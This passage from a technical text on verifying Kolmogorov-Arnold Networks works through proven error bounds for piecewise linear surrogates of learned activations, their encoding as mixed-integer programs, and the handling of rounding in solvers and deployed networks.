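Schwartz and colleagues derive such a proof from the slopes of the two functions. Let $e_{\text{grid}}$ be the largest gap at the grid points, $\psi'_{\max}$ the largest absolute slope of the curve, and $c_{\max}$ the largest absolute slope of the surrogate. Their theorem gives

$$\max_z |\psi(z) - \widehat\psi(z)| \;\le\; e_{\text{grid}} + (c_{\max} + \psi'_{\max})\,\Delta.$$

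To see why, take a point $z$ between the neighbouring grid points $n(j)$ and $n(j+1)$. By the mean value theorem, there is a point $z^*$ between $n(j)$ and $z$ with

$$\psi(z) - \psi(n(j)) = \psi'(z^*)\,(z - n(j)),$$

so the curve changes by at most $\psi'_{\max}\Delta$ on the way from $n(j)$ to $z$. The surrogate changes by at most $c_{\max}\Delta$. The gap at $n(j)$ is at most $e_{\text{grid}}$, and in the worst case the two functions move in opposite directions, which adds both changes to it.

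Measuring from the nearest grid point instead of the left one halves the correction, because no point is more than $\Delta/2$ from the nearest grid point. For a pinned surrogate, $c_{\max}$ needs no separate calculation, because the slope of each chord is the average slope of the curve between its endpoints and therefore $c_{\max}$ cannot exceed $\psi'_{\max}$.

The user can include the correction in the single-piece error, so that the dynamic program minimizes a proven error bound. Alternatively, the user can set a limit on the correction and choose $\Delta$ to meet it.

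### A sharper correction from the curvature

The slope correction allows for the curve and the surrogate to move apart over a whole grid step. But if a smooth curve is close to the surrogate at both ends of the step, any gap that opens between them must close again, and the curve's second derivative limits how wide the gap can get.

Let $d = \psi - \widehat\psi$ be the signed gap. If all breakpoints lie on the grid, the surrogate is a single straight line within each step, so $d'' = \psi''$ there. Draw the chord of $d$ from one end of the step to the other. Both ends lie between $-e_{\text{grid}}$ and $e_{\text{grid}}$, so the whole chord does too. By the chord error bound, $d$ departs from this chord by at most $\Delta^2\max|\psi''|/8$. Therefore

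$$\max_z |\psi(z) - \widehat\psi(z)| \;\le\; e_{\text{grid}} + \frac{\Delta^2}{8}\,\max_z|\psi''(z)|.$$

The dynamic program places every breakpoint on the grid, so its surrogates meet this condition. Methods that place breakpoints freely can add them to the sample points before checking the error. Without this step, a surrogate whose slope changes by $J$ in the middle of a grid step could have an additional error of up to $J\Delta/4$.

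The two corrections differ greatly for $\psi(z) = z^2$ on $[-1, 1]$. With 16 pinned pieces the smallest possible error is $1/256$, or about 0.0039. On a grid with $\Delta = 0.002$ the best surrogate has pieces of 62 and 63 steps, and its largest gap at the grid points is 0.003968. The slope of the curve reaches 2 and that of the surrogate about 1.875, so the slope correction is about 0.008, twice the error it corrects. The second derivative is 2, so the curvature correction is

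$$\frac{0.002^2 \cdot 2}{8} = 0.000001.$$

This gives a bound of 0.003969, which equals the true error because the largest gap on a 63-step piece lies halfway between two grid points. The slope correction gives a bound of 0.0117. With the curvature correction, even a surrogate with only ten pieces has a smaller proven error than that, about 0.0100.

Using ten times as many grid points divides the slope correction by 10 and the curvature correction by 100. To bring the correction for this curve below 0.0001, the slope formula needs about 78,000 steps, while the curvature formula needs 100. The dynamic program would take far too long on 78,000 steps, but the grid used for the proof can be finer than the grid used for the fit. Checking the finished surrogate takes only one evaluation per point, so a grid of a million points is feasible and the slope formula becomes practical. This is useful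 for curves with kinks, where the second derivative is not bounded.

### The correction missing from the published experiments

In their experiments, Schwartz and colleagues sample each spline at 1,000 points and omit the correction as negligible. The curvature formula supports this judgement for most smooth curves. With 1,000 steps, the correction equals the chord bound for 1,000 equal pieces, so it is $(k/1000)^2$ times the bound for $k$ equal pieces, or about 0.00026 times the bound for 16 pieces. The correction is larger relative to the error when the curve bends mostly in one place, because well-placed breakpoints then reduce the error far below the chord bound for equal pieces.

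The theorem in the paper does not support the same judgement. Its correction is twice the error for $z^2$ and can be an even larger multiple for an oscillating curve. For example, the Bessel function $J_0(20x)$ has a maximum slope of about 11.6 on $[0, 1]$, so with 1,000 steps the slope correction can reach 0.023, more than double the error of 0.01 that 50 equal pieces achieve. The curvature correction with the same steps is 0.000025.

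The omission matters because a proof has to account for every error, however small. Without the correction, a unit's true output may fall slightly outside the values that the MILP allows, and the network's true output may then fall outside the reported interval. The published output widths are therefore not strictly proven, though they are probably very close to provable ones. Repairing them would require adding the correction to each unit's local error bound and solving the MILPs again, without changing the surrogates.

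### Bounding the derivatives of a learned activation

Both corrections need a proven limit on a derivative. The largest derivative seen at sample points is not enough, for the same reason as before. Schwartz and colleagues assume a procedure that takes any interval and returns lower and upper limits on the slope there, within a fixed tolerance of the true extremes. The limits must enclose every slope for the proof to hold, and the tolerance serves only to keep the correction small. They do not specify how to build this procedure, which depends on the form of the unit.

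For a B-spline, the trained coefficients are enough. Hoang, Gupta and Harris (2026), in *Ultrafast On-Chip Online Learning via Spline Locality in Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, prove that a spline activation always lies between its smallest and largest coefficient. The basis functions are never negative and add up to 1, so the value of the spline is a weighted average of its coefficients. The derivative of a spline is another spline, one degree lower, so the same argument bounds the slope. On a grid with equal cells of width $\eta$, the coefficients of the first and second derivatives are

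$$\frac{c_{i+1} - c_i}{\eta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{c_{i+2} - 2c_{i+1} + c_i}{\eta^2}.$$

For example, a cubic spline with two cells of width 0.5 and coefficients $0,\ 1,\ 0.5,\ -0.5,\ 0$ has slope coefficients $2, -1, -2, 1$, so its slope lies between $-2$ and $2$. Its second-derivative coefficients are $-6, -2, 6$, so $|\psi''| \le 6$. With 1,000 steps over the two cells, the curvature correction is $7.5 \times 10^{-7}$.

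A spline with small coefficients can still have a steep slope, because the formulas divide by the cell width. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) notes that even with bounded coefficients, the maximum slope can grow in proportion to the number of knots, the points where cells meet. Refining a spline's grid during training can therefore require a finer grid for the proof.

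The roots of $\psi''$ can be used to find the exact range of the slope. On each cell the spline is a polynomial, so its slope is largest or smallest either at an end of the cell or where $\psi'' = 0$, which is a linear equation for a cubic spline. In the example above, $\psi''$ rises from $-2$ to $6$ across the second cell and is zero a quarter of the way along. The slope there is $-1.625$, and the exact range over both cells is $[-1.625, 0.5]$, much narrower than the $[-2, 2]$ obtained from the coefficients.

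The same approach can replace sampling in the final check of a cubic spline. On an interval where the spline is a single cubic and the surrogate is a single chord of slope $m$, the gap is largest at an endpoint or where $\psi'(z) = m$, which is a quadratic equation. Evaluating the gap at those points gives the exact maximum error, apart from rounding. High-degree polynomials, such as the Chebyshev polynomials in some KANs, require a numerical method that provably encloses every root of $\psi'(z) = m$.

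However, many KAN units are not pure splines. The usual activation, as *LTBs-KAN* (2026) describes it, is

$$\varphi(z) = w_b\, b(z) + w_s\, \mathrm{spline}(z),$$

where $b(z) = z/(1 + e^{-z})$ is a fixed function called SiLU and $w_b$ and $w_s$ are weights. A derivative bound must cover both terms. The second derivative of SiLU is largest at zero, where it equals $\tfrac12$, so $|\varphi''|$ is at most $\tfrac12|w_b|$ plus $|w_s|$ times the bound for the spline.

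For a sum of Gaussian bumps, the verifier can use interval arithmetic, which computes with lower and upper limits in place of single numbers. The slope of one bump is

$$-\frac{2c_k\,(z - \mu_k)}{h^2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(z - \mu_k)^2}{h^2}\right),$$

and its absolute value never exceeds about $0.86\,|c_k|/h$. Adding such limits over all bumps gives a valid bound, but it ignores cancellation. In $\exp(-z^2) - \exp(-(z - 0.1)^2)$ the two bumps nearly cancel, and the slope never exceeds 0.2 in size. Adding the separate limits gives 1.72. Interval arithmetic becomes much tighter when the verifier applies it to one short grid step at a time. On a step of length 0.002, the slope of each bump varies by at most 0.004, so the combined interval is at most 0.008 wide. Padé fractions need one extra precaution: if the interval for the denominator contains zero, the verifier must split the step further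 before dividing.

### Searching for the largest gap

A uniform grid samples as densely where the surrogate is almost exact as where it is worst. Lipschitz optimization concentrates samples in regions that could still contain the largest gap between the surrogate and the activation. It relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$ for this gap, which means that the gap's values at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points.

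For example, the surrogate $|z|$ for $z^2$ on $[0, 1]$ has gap $z - z^2$, whose slope lies between $-1$ and $1$, so $L = 1$. At the midpoint the gap is 0.25. Every other point is at most 0.5 away, so the gap is at most $0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75$ on the whole interval. Splitting twice gives four quarters. On the first quarter, the gap at the midpoint $z = 0.125$ is 0.109, so it is at most $0.109 + 0.125 = 0.234$ anywhere in that quarter. This is less than the 0.25 already found, so the search discards the first quarter and, by symmetry, the last. It keeps splitting the rest until the upper limit is close enough to the largest gap found. Proving this way that the gap is below 0.250001 takes a few thousand subintervals, compared with 500,000 if they all have equal length. Recomputing $L$ on each subinterval reduces the number further, because the gap is nearly flat around its maximum.

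*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses such a search to certify a sampled fit. Each curve describes how one pixel's brightness changes as an image rotates, shifts, shears or changes size. The method samples the transformation at random and uses linear programs to fit pieces that lie below the curve at all samples. The pieces may still rise above the curve elsewhere, so the search computes a bound on the largest violation, and the method lowers the pieces by that bound. A second set of pieces bounds the curve from above.

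The pixel curves have kinks, so the curvature correction does not apply. Batten and colleagues prove that the largest slope at the points where a derivative exists is still a valid Lipschitz constant, and they bound it separately on each smooth region. Their approach also covers transformations with several parameters, for which a uniform grid quickly becomes too large.

The search stops when its upper limit is within a tolerance of the largest violation found, and the algorithm returns that violation. The true maximum can be higher by up to the tolerance, which was 0.01 in the comparison of bound areas, so a sound shift must add the tolerance to the returned value. Likewise, the local error bound $e$ for a learned activation must be the search's upper limit.

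### The interval on which the bound holds

All of these arguments hold only on the pre-activation interval where the verifier sampled the curve and bounded its derivatives. Extending the last piece of the 16-piece surrogate for $z^2$ to $z = 1.5$ gives about 1.94, but the true value is 2.25. The error of 0.31 is about 80 times the bound proven for $[-1, 1]$.

The SiLU term is defined everywhere, as *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) points out, but the spline term falls to zero beyond its trained grid, where the basis functions no longer add up to 1. For example, a spline whose coefficients all equal 1 is constant on the grid but drops to 0 outside it, so it does not stay between its smallest and largest coefficients. To keep the coefficient bounds valid, the verifier can add zeros at both ends of the coefficient list before taking differences.

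The intervals passed between layers must also contain the values between sample points. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the robustness of KANs, passes a lower and an upper bound for each spline from layer to layer. If these bounds came from the lowest and highest sampled values, a missed peak would make the next interval too narrow and invalidate every error bound computed on it. Bounds can be safely computed from the finished surrogate instead. Its minimum and maximum lie at its breakpoints or at the ends of the interval, so widening the range between them by $e$ on each side encloses the unit's true output.

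For the MILP to be sound, only the original network's values have to stay inside the intervals. Each unit's true input then lies where its error bound holds, and the program allows its true output. Comparing the two networks directly can also require the surrogate network's values to stay inside, because its units receive slightly different inputs. Schwartz and colleagues' proof of their global error bound has this requirement because it uses the local error at the input each unit receives in the surrogate network. *Stability-Constrained Approximation in Spline KANs* (2026) makes its intervals large enough to absorb the approximation error, then proves that the values in both networks stay inside. For instance, a node in the second layer of a KAN that adds the outputs of 16 units with local error bounds of 0.01 can differ by at most 0.16 between the two networks, so extending its interval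 by 0.16 at each end before fitting the next units is enough.

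## Encoding the surrogate and its error in a mixed-integer program

Every unit now has a pre-activation interval, a surrogate and a local error bound. The verifier must express all three with linear constraints and binary variables so that a solver can use them. Four inequalities and one binary variable describe a ReLU exactly, and any continuous surrogate is a weighted sum of ReLUs.

### A surrogate as a sum of ReLUs

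On $[-2, 2]$, the unit $\psi(z) = (3z - z^3)/2$ falls from 1 to $-1$, rises back to 1 and falls to $-1$. Chords joining its values at $z = -2, -1, 1$ and $2$ form a three-piece surrogate with breakpoints $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ and slopes $-2$, $1$ and $-2$. The gap between $\psi$ and the surrogate is largest at $z = \pm\sqrt{7/3}$, which gives a local error bound of $e = 0.565$, rounded up.

Schwartz and colleagues prove that every continuous surrogate with $k \ge 2$ pieces satisfies

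$$\widehat\psi(z) = y_1 - m_0 \max(0, z_1 - z) + m_1 \max(0, z - z_1) + \sum_{j=2}^{k-1} (m_j - m_{j-1}) \max(0, z - z_j).$$

For the example this gives

$$\widehat\psi(z) = -1 + 2\max(0, -1 - z) + \max(0, z + 1) - 3\max(0, z - 1).$$

At $z = 2$ the terms are $-1 + 0 + 3 - 3 = -1$, as they should be.

The identity holds because both sides are continuous, equal $y_1$ at $z_1$, and have the same slopes. To the left of $z_1$ only the first ReLU is nonzero, and it contributes slope $m_0$. Just to the right of $z_1$ only the second is nonzero, and it contributes slope $m_1$. At each later breakpoint one more ReLU becomes nonzero, and its coefficient is the change in slope at that point.

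This form uses $k$ ReLUs for $k$ pieces, which is one more than necessary. Since $\max(0, z_1 - z) = \max(0, z - z_1) - (z - z_1)$, the two ReLUs at $z_1$ can share a binary variable:

$$\widehat\psi(z) = y_1 + m_0 (z - z_1) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} (m_j - m_{j-1}) \max(0, z - z_j).$$

The example becomes $-3 - 2z + 3\max(0, z+1) - 3\max(0, z-1)$. This form uses one fewer binary variable per unit, or 2,784 fewer in the weather-forecasting KAN. A surrogate with a single piece is a line and needs no binary variable.

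Written this way, the surrogate network is an ordinary ReLU network with one bounded unknown, the error, at each unit, so many existing tools can work with it. According to Schwartz and colleagues, verifiers such as Reluplex and Marabou, which combine logical search with linear arithmetic, can treat each error as another bounded real variable. Tools such as CROWN and DeepPoly, which propagate linear bounds through the layers, would need code changes to propagate the errors too.

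### The constraints for one shifted ReLU

Let $t = \max(0, z - z_j)$, where the input $z$ lies in $[l, u]$ and the breakpoint $z_j$ lies inside that interval. With a binary variable $w$, the constraints are

$$t \ge 0, \qquad t \ge z - z_j, \qquad t \le (u - z_j)\,w, \qquad t \le z - z_j + (z_j - l)(1 - w).$$

These are the usual ReLU constraints with $z - z_j$ in place of $z$. The big-M constants become $u - z_j$ and $z_j - l$, the distances from the breakpoint to the two ends of the interval.

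In their appendix, Schwartz and colleagues print a version without the shift. For a unit whose input $\alpha$ lies in $[-L, L]$, they encode $t = \max(0, \alpha - z_j)$ as

$$t \ge 0, \qquad t \ge \alpha, \qquad t \le L\,w, \qquad t \le \alpha + L(1 - w).$$

As written, these constraints describe $\max(0, \alpha)$. If $\alpha$ stands for the shifted argument $\alpha - z_j$, $L$ can be too small, because that argument can be as large as $L + |z_j|$.

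In the example, $L = 2$. At $z = 1.8$, the ReLU with breakpoint $-1$ should output 2.8, but the third constraint limits it to 2. Neither value of $w$ satisfies the constraints, so the program excludes this input and every other input above 1. The ReLU with breakpoint 1 likewise excludes every input below $-1$. The program still has solutions, so the solver gives no warning.

Suppose the network's output is $y = \psi(z) - z$, whose true range is $[-3, 3]$. On the inputs that remain, between $-1$ and $1$, the surrogate equals $z$, so the solver would report a range of $[-0.565, 0.565]$ and wrongly conclude that $y$ stays below 1. The printed formulas may contain only a slip in notation, but implementing them literally gives an unsound verifier. Using the shifted limits $u - z_j$ and $z_j - l$ fixes the problem. Replacing $L$ with $2L$ also fixes it, but makes the relaxation looser.

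A breakpoint $z_j$ may also lie outside $[l, u]$, for instance when the verifier reuses surrogates from a large input box for a smaller one. Then $z - z_j$ never changes sign on $[l, u]$, so the ReLU is either zero or linear there, and the encoding can drop the ReLU's binary variable.

Some solvers accept conditions of the form "if $w = 0$, then $t \le 0$" directly, which avoids big-M constants. Grimstad and Andersson (2019) caution in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* that such formulations tend to produce problems that are very hard to solve.

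### The error variable

The unit's output $v$ in the program is the surrogate plus an error variable:

$$v = \widehat\psi(z) + \epsilon, \qquad -e \le \epsilon \le e.$$

The error variable is continuous, so the solver never has to branch on it. It can take any value in its range at any input, which makes the feasible set larger than necessary. For $y = \psi(z) - z$, the correct program returns $[-3.565, 3.565]$. The extra 0.565 appears at $z = \pm 2$, where the surrogate is exact and the true error is zero.

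IBP alone does better here. It bounds $\psi$ by $[-1, 1]$ and $z$ by $[-2, 2]$, which gives exactly $[-3, 3]$. Adding the constraint $-1 \le v \le 1$ to the program recovers this range without new binary variables. Schwartz and colleagues do not list such constraints, which may explain why IBP gave narrower output intervals than their optimized surrogates on two of thirteen networks.

The range of $\epsilon$ can also depend on the piece. In the example, the middle piece has an error of only 0.193. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the binary variables for the breakpoints $-1$ and $1$, the constraint

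$$|\epsilon| \le 0.565\,(1 - w_1) + 0.193\,(w_1 - w_2) + 0.565\,w_2$$

applies the right bound on each piece. It amounts to two linear inequalities. The gain is small when the fitting algorithm has already made the errors of the pieces nearly equal. On a convex curve, where chords never fall below the curve, $\epsilon$ can range over $[-e, 0]$ instead, which halves its width.

### Why the optimum bounds the true output

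Choose any input $x$ from the set under study and run the original network on it. This run supplies a value for every variable in the program:

- $z$ is the input that the unit really receives.
- $t_j$ is $\max(0, z - z_j)$, and $w_j$ is 1 if $z > z_j$ and 0 otherwise.
- $\epsilon$ is the true gap $\psi(z) - \widehat\psi(z)$.
- $v$ is the true output $\psi(z)$.

These values satisfy all the constraints. The weighted sums hold because they are the network's own equations. The ReLU constraints hold because $z$ lies in $[l, u]$ and the constants cover that interval. The limits on $\epsilon$ hold because $e$ bounds the gap everywhere on the interval. Every true run is therefore a solution of the program, with the network's output $f(x)$ as its objective value, and

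$$\text{minimum of the program} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \text{maximum of the program}.$$

This argument holds for networks of any depth. In every layer, $\epsilon$ bounds the difference between a unit and its surrogate at the same input. Errors from earlier layers do not change that input, because the error variables in those layers restore the true outputs. The program therefore does not need a global error bound, meaning a bound on the gap between the original network and a network of surrogates without error variables.

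The proof rests on three conditions:

- Each pre-activation interval contains every input that the unit can receive.
- Each local error bound holds on the whole of that interval.
- Each big-M constant is at least as large as the distance it has to cover.

If one of them fails, the program may exclude some true runs, and its optimum may then lie inside the true range. Badly placed breakpoints or loose intervals admit solutions that no run of the network produces, so the computed range is wider than necessary but still correct.

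### Other encodings and their binary variables

A surrogate can be written as a sum of ReLUs or in other ways that use the coordinates of all its corners. Let $p_0 = l < p_1 < \cdots < p_k = u$ be the breakpoints and the ends of the interval, and let $q_i$ be the surrogate's value at $p_i$.

The convex combination encoding writes each point of the surrogate as a weighted average of corners:

$$z = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \lambda_i p_i, \qquad \widehat\psi(z) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \lambda_i q_i, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k} \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

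Without further conditions, these averages fill the convex hull of the surrogate, the smallest convex region that contains it. Keeping them on the surrogate requires that at most two weights be nonzero and that those two belong to neighbouring corners. A set of variables with this property is called a special ordered set of type 2, or SOS2. Many solvers accept SOS2 conditions and branch on them directly by setting all weights on one side of a corner to zero. Otherwise, one binary variable per piece can enforce the condition. Exactly one of these variables equals 1, which selects its piece, and only the corners of that piece can have positive weights.

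The incremental encoding fills the pieces from left to right. A variable $\delta_i$ between 0 and 1 records how much of piece $i$ lies to the left of $z$:

$$z = p_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \delta_i (p_i - p_{i-1}), \qquad \widehat\psi(z) = q_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \delta_i (q_i - q_{i-1}).$$

The constraints $\delta_i \ge b_i \ge \delta_{i+1}$, with $k - 1$ binary variables $b_i$, prevent a piece from starting to fill before the previous one is full. At $z = 0$ in the example, $\delta_1 = 1$, $\delta_2 = \tfrac12$ and $\delta_3 = 0$.

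The logarithmic encoding gives each piece a binary code, so that $k$ pieces need only $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ variables. Neighbouring pieces must have codes that differ in a single digit. With four pieces, the codes 00, 01, 11 and 10 work, and the constraints on the weights are

$$\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 \le 1 - b_1, \qquad \lambda_3 + \lambda_4 \le b_1, \qquad \lambda_0 + \lambda_4 \le 1 - b_2, \qquad \lambda_2 \le b_2.$$

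For instance, setting $b_1 = 0$ and $b_2 = 1$ forces $\lambda_0$, $\lambda_3$ and $\lambda_4$ to zero, so only $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the weights on the two ends of the second piece, can be nonzero.

| Encoding | Binary variables for $k$ pieces | 5 pieces | 16 pieces | Weather KAN, 5 pieces per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of $k$ ReLUs | $k$ | 5 | 16 | 13,920 |
| Line plus $k-1$ ReLUs | $k - 1$ | 4 | 15 | 11,136 |
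| Convex combination, one binary per piece | $k$ | 5 | 16 | 13,920 |
| Incremental | $k - 1$ | 4 | 15 | 11,136 |
| Logarithmic | $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ | 3 | 4 | 8,352 |

The encodings also differ in their LP relaxations. For the three that use corners, the relaxation of a single unit is the convex hull of its surrogate. The sum-of-ReLUs encoding relaxes each ReLU separately and can be looser when the curve is not convex. At $z = 0$ in the example, the hull allows surrogate values from $-1$ to $1$, while the ReLU sum allows $-1.5$ to $1.5$.

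Fewer binary variables do not guarantee a faster solution. In the four-piece example, setting $b_2 = 0$ leaves the first and last pieces, which lie at opposite ends of the interval, so the relaxation barely improves. In the incremental encoding, setting a binary variable always leaves a connected stretch to one side of a breakpoint. Grimstad and Andersson mention good results for a logarithmic encoding of functions with two or more inputs, compared with encodings in which the number of binary variables grows linearly with the number of pieces. Schwartz and colleagues describe only the sum of ReLUs, so whether another encoding would solve their KANs faster is an open question.

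### Stronger formulations for a unit and its inputs

Even a convex hull for each unit can be loose, because it depends only on the weighted sum and not on the individual inputs. For example, let $t = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with both inputs between 0 and 1. When $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, the big-M relaxation allows any output from 0 to 0.5. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, the true output is 0, and adding the valid inequalities $t \le x_1$ and $t \le x_2$ excludes every other value.

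In *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022) develop such inequalities for activations with any number of pieces. They model the activation and its $n$ incoming values together, with one binary variable per piece and no additional continuous variables. Their formulation is ideal, meaning all binary variables equal 0 or 1 at every corner of the LP relaxation. For a network with one such unit, the relaxation alone would give the exact range.

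The drawback is that a single ReLU with $n$ nonzero weights can need $2^n$ inequalities. In the weather-forecasting KAN, 168 units feed each hidden node, so one ReLU applied to such a node could require more than $10^{50}$ inequalities.

No solver can store that many inequalities, so the method starts with a few and adds others as needed. After the solver solves each relaxation, a separation procedure looks for an inequality that the current solution violates. A general linear programming method could do this, but a single simplex step may take $O(n^2k^2)$ operations. For staircase functions, whose slopes are all either zero or one common value $s$, Anh-Nguyen and Huchette find a violated inequality in $O(n \log n + \max\{k, n\})$ operations. They then build on this procedure to handle general piecewise linear activations.

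A learned activation's surrogate usually has many different slopes, so it falls under the general case. In the published experiments, the stronger formulation reduced computing time for quantized networks, whose activations are step functions. A benefit for splines is plausible but untested. It should be greatest for deep spline networks, where each unit receives its own weighted sum. In a KAN, all the units that leave a node share one sum, but the formulation would treat each unit separately.

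### Tighter intervals and what they cost

Narrower pre-activation intervals help in several ways. They reduce the big-M constants, which tightens the relaxation. For one ReLU, the relaxed output exceeds the true output by at most

$$\frac{(u - z_j)(z_j - l)}{u - l},$$

with the maximum at the breakpoint. For the breakpoint $-1$, narrowing the interval from $[-2, 2]$ to $[-1.5, 1.5]$ lowers this excess from 0.75 to about 0.42. Narrowing it to $[-1, 1]$ removes both binary variables, because the surrogate is a single line there.

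If the verifier also refits a learned activation's surrogate on an interval half as wide, the same number of pieces typically gives about a quarter of the error.

A verifier can tighten the IBP intervals by solving linear programs, as Ehlers does, or by solving a MILP over the earlier layers for each node. The soundness proof applies to these smaller programs too, so the resulting intervals contain every true value. If the solver runs out of time on a MILP, its proven bound is still valid, though looser.

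Grimstad and Andersson compared these options on ten small ReLU networks with random weights, each with three inputs and hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 nodes. The mean distance between a node's lower and upper limits was 3.66 with interval arithmetic, 1.94 with linear programs and 1.26 with MILPs. In a separate application to oil production, the solver found no feasible solution within the time limit without tightening, but solved the problem to optimality with it.

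They also tested limits on the network's output. When the verifier looks for a violation of one property, such as an output above 5, it can add the constraint $y \ge 5$ and tighten every interval for violating inputs only. This hardly helped the linear programs, where the mean distance was 1.91 instead of 1.94 even when the output was fixed at zero. Only MILPs that included the whole network improved significantly.

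Tightening can take longer than the time it saves. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, using 96 networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The linear programs were much faster than the MILPs and mostly gave similar bounds. The difference between the bounds grew quickly with depth, and in the worst case, on a network with ten hidden layers, the linear program's bound was twice the MILP's.

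Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds in verification problems with a time limit of one hour. On shallow networks, crude bounds from the size of the weights worked about as well as the others. Bounds from linear programs gave the best results overall, and bounds from MILPs were best on the deepest networks. They therefore suggest using crude bounds in the first layers, linear programs in the middle layers and MILPs in the last layers.

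The gain is more limited for KANs than for these networks, because a node in a KAN's first hidden layer adds up functions of separate inputs, and in a box the inputs vary independently. All the functions can therefore reach their maxima at once, and IBP gives the exact interval as long as it has the exact range of each function. The weather-forecasting KAN has only one hidden layer, so there is nothing left to tighten before the output. A KAN that predicts knee angles for a prosthesis has hidden layers of eight and four nodes. Only the second layer can benefit, and tightening its bounds takes eight optimization problems, two per node.

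In deeper KANs, the tightened intervals for one layer depend on the surrogates of the layers before it, so the verifier also has to fit and tighten layer by layer. Repeating this for each new input box loses the advantage of reusing one set of surrogates.

### Rounding in the solver

The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but MILP solvers usually compute in double precision, with about 16 significant digits. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding matters in both the verifier's computation and the network's execution. Rounding errors have led verifiers to accept false claims.

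Solvers also use deliberate tolerances that are much larger than rounding errors. Gurobi, the solver in Schwartz and colleagues' experiments, by default accepts constraint violations of up to $10^{-6}$ and treats a binary variable within $10^{-5}$ of 0 or 1 as an integer. With a big-M constant of 10,000, a value of $w = 10^{-5}$ lets a ReLU that should be off output 0.1. These two tolerances allow extra solutions, which widen the range and may cause a false alarm, but on their own they do not produce a false proof.

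The optimality gap is more dangerous. By default, the solver stops when its best solution and its proven bound differ by less than 0.01 percent. If the maximum is about 4, the best solution can be 0.0004 too low. A verifier must therefore use the proven bound rather than the objective value of the best solution.

The solver computes the bound itself in approximate arithmetic. The bound comes from multipliers, one for each constraint, which prove that the objective of a linear program cannot exceed a certain value. The solver accepts multipliers that are wrong by up to $10^{-6}$ per variable. With 10,000 variables that each range over an interval of width 1, the bound could be wrong by as much as 0.01.

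A simple correction makes such a bound safe. Suppose the program is to maximize $x_1 + x_2$ subject to $3x_1 + 3x_2 \le 2$, with both variables between 0 and 1. The correct multiplier is $\tfrac13$, which gives the maximum $\tfrac23$. If the solver returns 0.333 and multiplies it by 2, it gets 0.666, which is too low. But every solution satisfies

$$x_1 + x_2 = 0.333\,(3x_1 + 3x_2) + 0.001\,(x_1 + x_2) \le 0.666 + 0.002 = 0.668.$$

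The last term uses the limits on the variables to cover the error in the multiplier. The same calculation works for any linear program whose variables all have finite limits, as they do in this encoding. To certify a whole branch-and-bound run, a program has to repeat the calculation for every subproblem that the solver discarded and confirm that those subproblems cover all cases. Some solvers can instead compute in exact rational arithmetic or write a certificate for a separate program to check, but both options take extra time.

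The numbers that enter the MILP also need careful rounding. The standard method is outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the exact result stays between them. The verifier can compute the pre-activation intervals this way and round the error bounds and big-M constants up. The slopes of a surrogate also change slightly when stored. The simplest solution is to prove the local error bound for the surrogate with its stored coefficients, since that is the function the solver receives.

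In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) argue that MILP solvers cannot guarantee numerical soundness. Their direct test of Gurobi is weak evidence for this, because it used a system of trigonometric equations instead of a MILP. The solver's answer missed the guaranteed intervals by about $10^{-14}$, far below its tolerances.

Their other experiment gives an idea of how much outward rounding can slow verification. They ran several verifiers on nine small test problems, with a limit of five minutes each. PyRAT, which rounds outward when it runs on a CPU, finished one of the nine there. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to the time the CPU spends repeatedly switching its rounding mode. Their own solver, JET, rounds outward throughout and reached a conclusion on two.

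### Rounding in the network

Even an exact solver's proof applies to the network in real arithmetic. The deployed network rounds after every operation, often to single precision (about seven significant digits), so its outputs can fall slightly outside the proven range.

No fixed safety margin covers rounding errors for all networks, because these errors depend on the size of the intermediate values. Murray added large constants to one layer of a digit classifier and subtracted their effect in the next. In real arithmetic the changes almost cancel, and accuracy on test images fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. But the gap between the real and the floating-point outputs grew by a factor of about a million. A learned activation can also amplify rounding errors within a single unit. If two overlapping Gaussian bumps have weights of $10^6$ and $-10^6$, rounding each term to single precision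 can cause an error of 0.06, even where the terms cancel.

Murray addresses this by bounding the rounding error separately over the whole set of inputs and requiring the property to hold by a margin at least as large as that bound. The theory covers activations that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as the ReLU. It excludes smooth curves like the sigmoid, and therefore also splines of degree two or higher, though Murray expects these would add only one more term to the bound.

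The error variable can include that term. If the computed value of $\psi(z)$ differs from the exact one by at most $\rho$, the range of $\epsilon$ becomes $[-e - \rho,\; e + \rho]$. Each weighted sum needs its own small error variable. Once the pre-activation intervals also contain the computed values, the soundness proof applies to the network as it runs on the machine. These terms have to stay small to be useful. In Murray's comparison at single precision, the verifier GPUPoly, which adds a rounding term for every product, lost most of its certificates on three of five models.

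A more direct approach is to verify the program code that computes the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports the results of eight software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without a supplied model of the mathematical library, the verifier ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. The library matters for curved activations because different libraries round functions such as the exponential differently. Another verifier, CBMC, raised 121 false alarms without a library model and 25 with one based on the MUSL library.

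## What non-convex activations cost

A curve is convex where its slope never decreases and concave where its slope never increases. It changes from one to the other at an inflection point. The parabola $z^2$ is convex everywhere, while the unit $\psi(z) = (3z - z^3)/2$ from the encoding example is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. A cubic spline can have an inflection point in every grid cell.

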